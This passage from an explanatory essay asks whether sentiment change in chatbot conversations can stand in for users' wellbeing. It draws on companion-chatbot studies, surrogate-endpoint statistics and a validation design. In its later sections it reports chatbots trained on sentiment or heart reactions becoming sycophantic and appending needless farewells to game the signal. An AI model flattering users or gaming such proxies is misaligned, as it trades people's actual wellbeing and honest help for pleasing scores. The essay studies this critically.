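That result is weaker than it looks, because the group has only ten people and the rebound is probably not statistically significant. The paper reports a p-value of .040, but its test statistic (Z) of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about .29. The error is probably in the p-value, because Z is consistent with the rest of the table. The table also gives the strength of each trend, called tau, and in this group's other two rows Z is about 6.1 times tau. In the rebound's row, 6.1 times the reported tau of 0.174 is 1.06, almost exactly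 the reported Z.

Over the full two weeks, depression scores fell in both of the more distressed groups (p = .036 and p = .001). This isn't good evidence of a benefit, because the study had no control group and the researchers grouped participants partly by their initial depression scores, so regression to the mean could explain the fall.

The nearest thing to a falling baseline is in the mainly anxious group. Their mood tended to rise slightly within each day, but their daily level fell between the first day and the sixth (p = .024). However, the paper lists tests for 41 different stretches of days across the four groups, and only two of them fall below the usual threshold of .05. That is about what chance alone would produce. (The stretches overlap, so this is only a rough guide.)

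Deng and colleagues also noticed that changes in mood had little to do with how risky a conversation was. Mood seemed to depend more on whether the character gave users what they wanted. In one of the chats they quote, a user dismembers an imaginary enemy with the character's encouragement, and the user's mood rises by one emoji. In another, the character refuses a sexual request, and the user's mood falls by two. These examples are hand-picked, but they fit what the research on sycophancy suggests about pleasing replies.

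The authors had interviewed 16 other users beforehand. One described feeling "relieved and comforted" during a chat, but realising afterwards that he would rather talk to the character than to people, "and that realization feels bad". A mood rating taken at the end of the chat would have recorded only the relief.

### Loneliness after a chat and after several weeks

The research on loneliness is more favourable to chatbots, at least over short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to an AI companion, both in a single session and over seven days. The week-long experiment included a control condition.

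Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). It worked better than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. The relief seemed to come from feeling heard, which De Freitas and his co-authors examined by comparing a full companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot. They also repeated the main experiment but asked people to rate their loneliness only after the conversation, in case people had reported an improvement because they remembered their first answer.

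This is good evidence that a conversation can change how people feel, but weaker evidence about lasting wellbeing, because the relief was temporary. A woman might feel less lonely after each evening's chat for a week and still wake up just as lonely every morning.

In the three-week trial reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they felt the activity had affected their relationships.

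The chatbot users did report a stronger wish to connect with others after one week (an average of 1.95, against 1.46 for the word-game group) and again after two. That could be a benefit, if talking to the chatbot made them want more company. It could also mean that the conversations left them wanting something the chatbot couldn't provide. We would need to know whether they went on to spend more time with people to tell which explanation is right.

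A chatbot designed for wellbeing may do more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing, compared with students who weren't given the app. The link from better mood to better wellbeing may therefore hold for some products and not others, and a company can't assume that it holds for its own general-purpose assistant.

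OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested ChatGPT in a four-week trial with 981 users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants became slightly less lonely on average, but also spent slightly less time socialising. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

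People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This doesn't prove that heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to talk beyond a required five minutes a day, and someone having a lonely month may well talk for longer.

The researchers did assign the topics at random. People given a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything (p = .02), although they depended on the chatbot less. A conversation about gratitude is likely to contain many positive words, so an analyst scoring the logs would probably have expected these people to be less lonely. The calculation adjusts for time spent chatting, which the topic affected. The result also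 comes from the March 2025 version of the paper, which the authors have since revised, so it needs confirmation.

The same project linked chat logs to surveys, as an analysis of sentiment would need to do. Phang and colleagues compared how often a classifier found emotional cues in users' conversations with how the same users responded to statements such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend". These responses measure attachment more than whether someone's life is going well. But the method would work equally well with a sentiment score and a wellbeing questionnaire, and would show directly whether users whose messages become more positive are doing better.

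### A year or more

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for role-play chatbots, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used chatbots more intensively, who used them for company, or who confided in them tended to keep doing so, and those still doing so at the second survey had lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for much of the link. The indirect effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw rather than the reverse. The results also may not represent the 62.9% of participants who dropped out. The researchers did not measure mood changes during conversations, so the study can't show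 whether those who fared worst had felt better after each chat.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, also covered a long period, but they analysed what people wrote. They identified 3,451 active users of Replika, a companion app, from their Reddit posts, and collected everything these users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika community. Compared with similar Reddit users, the Replika users wrote more about grief and about other people after that first post, but their language also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

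Unlike a chat log analysis, this study follows what Replika users write on Reddit over many months, so their politeness to the chatbot doesn't affect the results. But people may download a companion app because their lives are already getting worse, and matching them with similar users can't fully correct for a bereavement or divorce they never mentioned online. People also talk about being lonely on Replika forums, so some of them may have written more about loneliness without becoming lonelier.

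## When a short-term measure can stand in for a later outcome

Waiting for enough patients to die or recover can take years, so medical researchers may judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that they accept in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of tumour progression, which can stand in for death from cancer. A company that judges a chatbot by sentiment change is also using a surrogate, and the rules that statisticians have worked out for drugs apply to it too.

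### Prentice's criteria

A strong correlation with the outcome might seem enough to make a measure a good surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for more. He proposed that a measure deserves the name only if testing whether treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. He turned this definition into two conditions:

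λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

λ(t; S) ≠ λ(t)

Here λ is the rate at which patients die, or reach whatever the true outcome is, at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. The inequality holds only if the surrogate helps predict the outcome. The equation is much harder to satisfy. It holds only if, once we know a patient's surrogate history, knowing which treatment she received does not help us predict her outcome. Any effect the treatment has on the outcome must therefore show up in the surrogate.

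For a chatbot, x is the version of the model, S is sentiment change and the outcome is wellbeing some weeks later. Suppose a company looks only at users whose sentiment rose by one label. Among those who talked to version A, 60% are doing well a month later, compared with 40% of those who talked to version B. The equation fails because users with the same rise have different prospects depending on which version they talked to.

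A surrogate that works for one set of treatments can fail for another. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a fair surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to suit a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, sentiment change might pass the test when two chatbot versions differ in how clearly they explain things, but fail it when they differ in how readily they agree with the user.

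Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often a measure would meet his conditions. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol between its two groups but not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. The evidence that these three factors cause heart disease is much stronger than the evidence that a change in sentiment affects any later outcome.

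### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat and killed patients

A bad surrogate can make a harmful treatment look beneficial. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) gave the name "surrogate paradox" to cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate leads to a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are at greater risk of sudden death, so it seemed reasonable to expect that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave 2,309 patients one of three such drugs, which suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). They then randomly assigned these 1,727 patients, in whom a drug had already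 succeeded by the surrogate measure, to receive a drug or a placebo.

The researchers stopped the part of the trial that involved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the totals after an average of ten months:

- on one of the two drugs: 63 of 755 patients died (8.3%)
- on placebo: 26 of 743 patients died (3.5%)

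That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial's full report, *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), shows that 43 patients on the drugs died of an abnormal heart rhythm, compared with 16 on placebo. The researchers did not know why the drugs increased these deaths.

Treating a rise in sentiment as proof that a chatbot conversation did someone good would repeat the mistake made with the heart drugs, though nothing suggests that a chatbot that cheers people up does harm on that scale. The extra heartbeats were associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs did suppress them, but only a count of deaths in a randomised trial revealed the harm.

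The statistician VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging whether a surrogate might mislead in this way, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises. They carry over easily to sentiment change:

- Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? A chatbot that blames the sister may cheer the woman up while making her less willing to apologise.
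- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? People with close friends may write more cheerfully and also fare better, whatever the chatbot does.
- Could the treatment improve the surrogate in people other than those whose outcome depends on it? A version that jokes more may raise the sentiment of contented users, who gain little from it, and do nothing for depressed users, who might have gained a lot.

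A surrogate is reasonably safe to use if the answer to each question is "probably not". For sentiment change, the experiments on sycophancy suggest that a bypass is quite possible.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with a better surrogate must tend to have a better outcome, the treatment must improve the surrogate, and people with the same surrogate value must do at least as well with the treatment as without it. A company that randomly assigns users to chatbot versions but has only their conversation logs can check only whether a new version improves the surrogate. To check the other two conditions, it needs to know how users fared later.

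### Why two positive links don't make a positive chain

Even if written sentiment correlates with mood and mood correlates with wellbeing, sentiment may not correlate with wellbeing. Safer and Watson (2008) point out in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* that this kind of inference is invalid. Good Morning America cites a counterexample from baseball. Among regular batters for the New York Yankees, those who hit more triples had more base hits, and those with more base hits had more home runs. But triples and home runs did not go together, presumably because triples depend on speed and home runs on strength.

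*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the exact limits. Call the correlation of sentiment with mood a, and that of mood with wellbeing b. Sentiment then consists of a part that follows mood and a remainder that has nothing to do with mood, and so does wellbeing. The two remainders can still be correlated with each other. If that correlation is c, then:

correlation of sentiment with wellbeing = ab + c × √((1 - a²)(1 - b²))

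If a and b are both 0.5, the correlation between sentiment and wellbeing is 0.25 + 0.75c. Since c can be anything from -1 to 1, the correlation can be anywhere from -0.5 to 1. Without any other information, the best guess is that the remainders are unrelated (c = 0), which gives 0.25. So the two positive links are some reason to expect a positive correlation between sentiment and wellbeing, but a much weaker one than either link.

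In chatbot conversations, the remainder of sentiment includes polite thanks and the user's pleasure at hearing they were right. The remainder of wellbeing includes things like whether the user is on speaking terms with their sister. If flattery raises the remainder of sentiment and damages that of wellbeing, the correlation between the two remainders, c, is negative, and a value of -1/3 is enough to reduce the overall correlation between sentiment and wellbeing to zero.

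If sentiment correlates positively with mood, and mood with later wellbeing, sentiment is certain to correlate positively with wellbeing only when the first two correlations are strong. Andersen's *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the condition as a² + b² > 1, where a and b are the two correlations. If they are equal, each has to exceed 0.71. Eberhardt and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between the tone of a therapy session and the patient's positive emotions. Mood would then have to correlate with wellbeing at more than 0.94 to guarantee a positive correlation between tone and wellbeing, and a short mood rating is unlikely to correlate that strongly.

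A company usually wants to compare versions of its chatbot, but even a high correlation between sentiment and wellbeing would only describe differences between users. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that in medicine, a measure may predict very well which patients live longest, yet a treatment that improves the measure may not lengthen anyone's life, for example if the treatment's toxicity grows along with its benefit.

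### A study that would validate sentiment change

A company could test directly whether sentiment change can stand in for later wellbeing. With users' consent, it would randomly assign them to several versions of the model for a month and record the sentiment change in their conversations. Users would fill in a validated wellbeing questionnaire at the start and again some weeks after the month ended. The company would then estimate each version's effect on sentiment change and on wellbeing. If the versions that raise sentiment most also raise wellbeing most, sentiment change is a usable surrogate for comparing versions like these.

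Statisticians measure this with the trial-level R², the share of the variation in treatments' effects on the outcome that their effects on the surrogate account for. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe other calculations that would be more useful to a company about to release a model. One estimates the probability that the next version will raise the surrogate but harm the outcome. Another estimates how much the surrogate must rise before harm becomes unlikely. They also show how to estimate the risk separately for different groups, which matters because a version that suits most users could be bad for depressed ones.

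Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions at the usual threshold, each version needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.1, which is small but plausible for a chatbot, would take 1,570 people per version. Testing ten versions would need about 15,700 people to answer the final questionnaire. If only 28% of participants answered it, as in Anthropic's follow-up survey, the company would have to enrol about 56,000 people. Adjusting for people's starting scores could halve these numbers if the starting and final scores correlate at about 0.7.

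The number of versions matters as much as the number of people, since each version contributes only one point to the comparison. Even if the company measured ten versions perfectly and found a correlation of 0.8 between their effects on sentiment and on wellbeing, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.34 to 0.95. The versions should also differ in the ways that worry people, such as warmth and willingness to disagree, because a correlation among ten nearly identical models is weak evidence that sentiment would track wellbeing in a model that flatters users.

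Before agreeing to take part, users should know that the versions differ in manner, that a program will score their messages, and that they can leave at any time without losing access. It is better if they don't know which version they have. The company should test only versions it would be willing to release, and have a way to reach people whose answers suggest they are in danger. People who consent may differ from those who don't, so the result will apply best to users like those who consented.

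Privacy is easier to protect because the analysis needs only the sentiment scores, not the messages. The company can score each conversation automatically and pass on only the scores, with a random code in place of the account name. A separate team can hold the key that links codes to accounts and destroy it once the last questionnaire is in. Phang and colleagues have already linked chat logs to questionnaires for participants in a trial.

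Kirk and colleagues carried out much of this design using graded model variants, but they collected mood ratings instead of measuring sentiment. The variants that raised mood had no measurable effect on emotional health. If mood fails to stand in for emotional health in a trial like that, written sentiment, which is only weakly related to mood, is unlikely to do better. Scoring the transcripts for sentiment would be an easy way to check.

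### An alarm, a comparison and a training target

How valid a measure sentiment change must be depends on how the company uses it. The least demanding use is to flag conversations in which the user's tone turns sharply negative, so that a person or a second program can look at them. For this use, the measure only has to find problems more often than picking conversations at random would, and it need not satisfy Prentice's conditions.

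If 1% of conversations go seriously wrong, and sentiment falls sharply in 20% of those and in 2% of the rest, then about 9% of the conversations with a sharp fall have gone wrong, nine times the overall rate. Flagging sharp falls would therefore be useful, but it would miss four out of five of the bad conversations, including those in which users sound elated. The absence of a sharp fall is thus little evidence that a conversation went well.

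Comparing model versions requires more, because the company releases whichever version scores higher and nobody checks the result by reading the conversations. This is safe only if effects on sentiment predict effects on wellbeing across the kinds of versions being compared. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a warning, since users' ratings had favoured it. Until a study like the one above exists, a company can reasonably treat a drop in sentiment as a reason to investigate a new version, but it shouldn't treat a rise as a reason to release one.

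Using sentiment as a training target requires the strongest evidence that it predicts the later outcome. A company comparing versions of a chatbot chooses among a few that its developers made for other reasons, while training tries out a vast number of replies and reinforces whatever raises the score, even if it helps no one.

Developers have trained chatbots on users' sentiment for years. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, rewarded a chatbot when users expressed positive sentiment and when their sentiment turned from negative to positive, which is very close to rewarding sentiment change. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a chatbot trained on users' positive sentiment did well when people rated the quality of their chats, but one trained only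 to avoid repetition did better. The sentiment-trained chatbot's ratings are a good result for people who want a pleasant chat, but raters judged the conversation, not its effect on their lives.

*RLVER* (2025) uses a simulated user instead of real ones to train a chatbot. The simulator keeps an emotion score from 0 to 100 and updates it after every reply, and the chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100. The chatbot therefore learns to raise a program's estimate of how a distressed person would feel. Gong and colleagues found that simulated help-seekers seem to recover on a set schedule, largely regardless of what the counsellor does, so such a score may be easier to raise than a real person's mood.

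### What happens when a model optimises a proxy

The clearest evidence of what goes wrong comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Love Reactions, the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers used a million examples to train a smaller model to predict which replies would get a Love Reaction. They then trained a chatbot to write replies that the predictor scored highly, while also rewarding it for being helpful and safe.

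The hearts looked like a good proxy beforehand. Users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on real users. But the developers had not optimised any of those versions for hearts.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, training the chatbot with the predictor raised hearts from users by 9.7% when the predictor had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one. Most visibly, the chatbot became more positive and bubbly. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The predictor also tended to give lower scores to replies that rightly refused a request, because users seldom reward a refusal. With too much optimisation, the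 chatbot began to add needless closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Users often give a heart to end a conversation on a warm note, so goodbyes and hearts occurred together in the original data. Training the model to get hearts could not by itself make more conversations deserve a warm ending, but the model could write the ending anyway. A chatbot trained on sentiment change could likewise raise its score by saying goodbye, because users' thanks and farewells fall in the messages that determine the score.

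This is how optimisation weakens a proxy. Take 100 conversations, of which 40 help the user. Before training, 20 end with warm thanks, and 16 of those 20 helped, so a warm ending means an 80% chance that the user benefited. Training then teaches the chatbot to coax warm thanks out of 30 of the other 80 conversations, regardless of whether it helped. Since 24 of those 80 helped, about 9 of the 30 will have. Now:

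chance that a warm ending means benefit = (16 + 9) / (20 + 30) = 50%

Warm endings have risen from 20 to 50, but the chatbot has not helped any more people. The original 80% was correct when it was measured, but it stopped being correct because the model had learned to produce warm endings without helping people.

Developers can slow the weakening of the proxy. Jaques and colleagues penalised their model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, as did Han and colleagues, who also recommend using the predictor only together with checks on helpfulness, safety and accuracy. These measures do not repair the proxy, however. In Prentice's terms, the trained model is a new treatment, so a company that trained a model on sentiment change would have to validate the measure again afterwards.

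A developer can't validate hearts or sentiment as measures of wellbeing by checking whether they predict return visits, because return visits are also a proxy. The Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed tended to have lower wellbeing if their use was still intensive a year later.

### Cheap additions to the score

A company that cannot run the full study could still collect better evidence than sentiment change. Three additions would cost little.

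The easiest measure to collect is the user's sentiment at the start of the next conversation, which is already in the logs. Closing thanks don't affect it, and a series of these scores would show a falling baseline. But it exists only for people who come back. Someone who made up with her sister may not return for months, while someone who feels worse may return the next evening, so the average opening score could be low even for a chatbot that helps. It is best to compare each user's score with her own earlier opening scores, if the company's privacy rules allow it to link her conversations.

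A one-question check-in, such as "How are you feeling now?" with answers from 0 to 10, measures mood instead of wording. Asking again the next day shows whether any improvement lasted overnight. But people tire of questions. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, participants were told to vote on the chatbot's replies but did so too rarely to train it well. A company would do better to ask a small random sample of users than to ask everyone after every chat, and to check whether users who ignore the question began the chat with different sentiment from those who answer.

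A delayed survey is the only one of the three that measures wellbeing. The WHO-5 takes a minute or two, and a company could send it to a random sample of each version's users after four weeks. The survey is slow, many people won't answer, and small differences between versions will be undetectable unless the sample runs to thousands. But a company with millions of users can find thousands of volunteers more easily than almost any clinical researcher. If the company could add only one measure, it should choose the survey, with opening sentiment as a weekly check between surveys.
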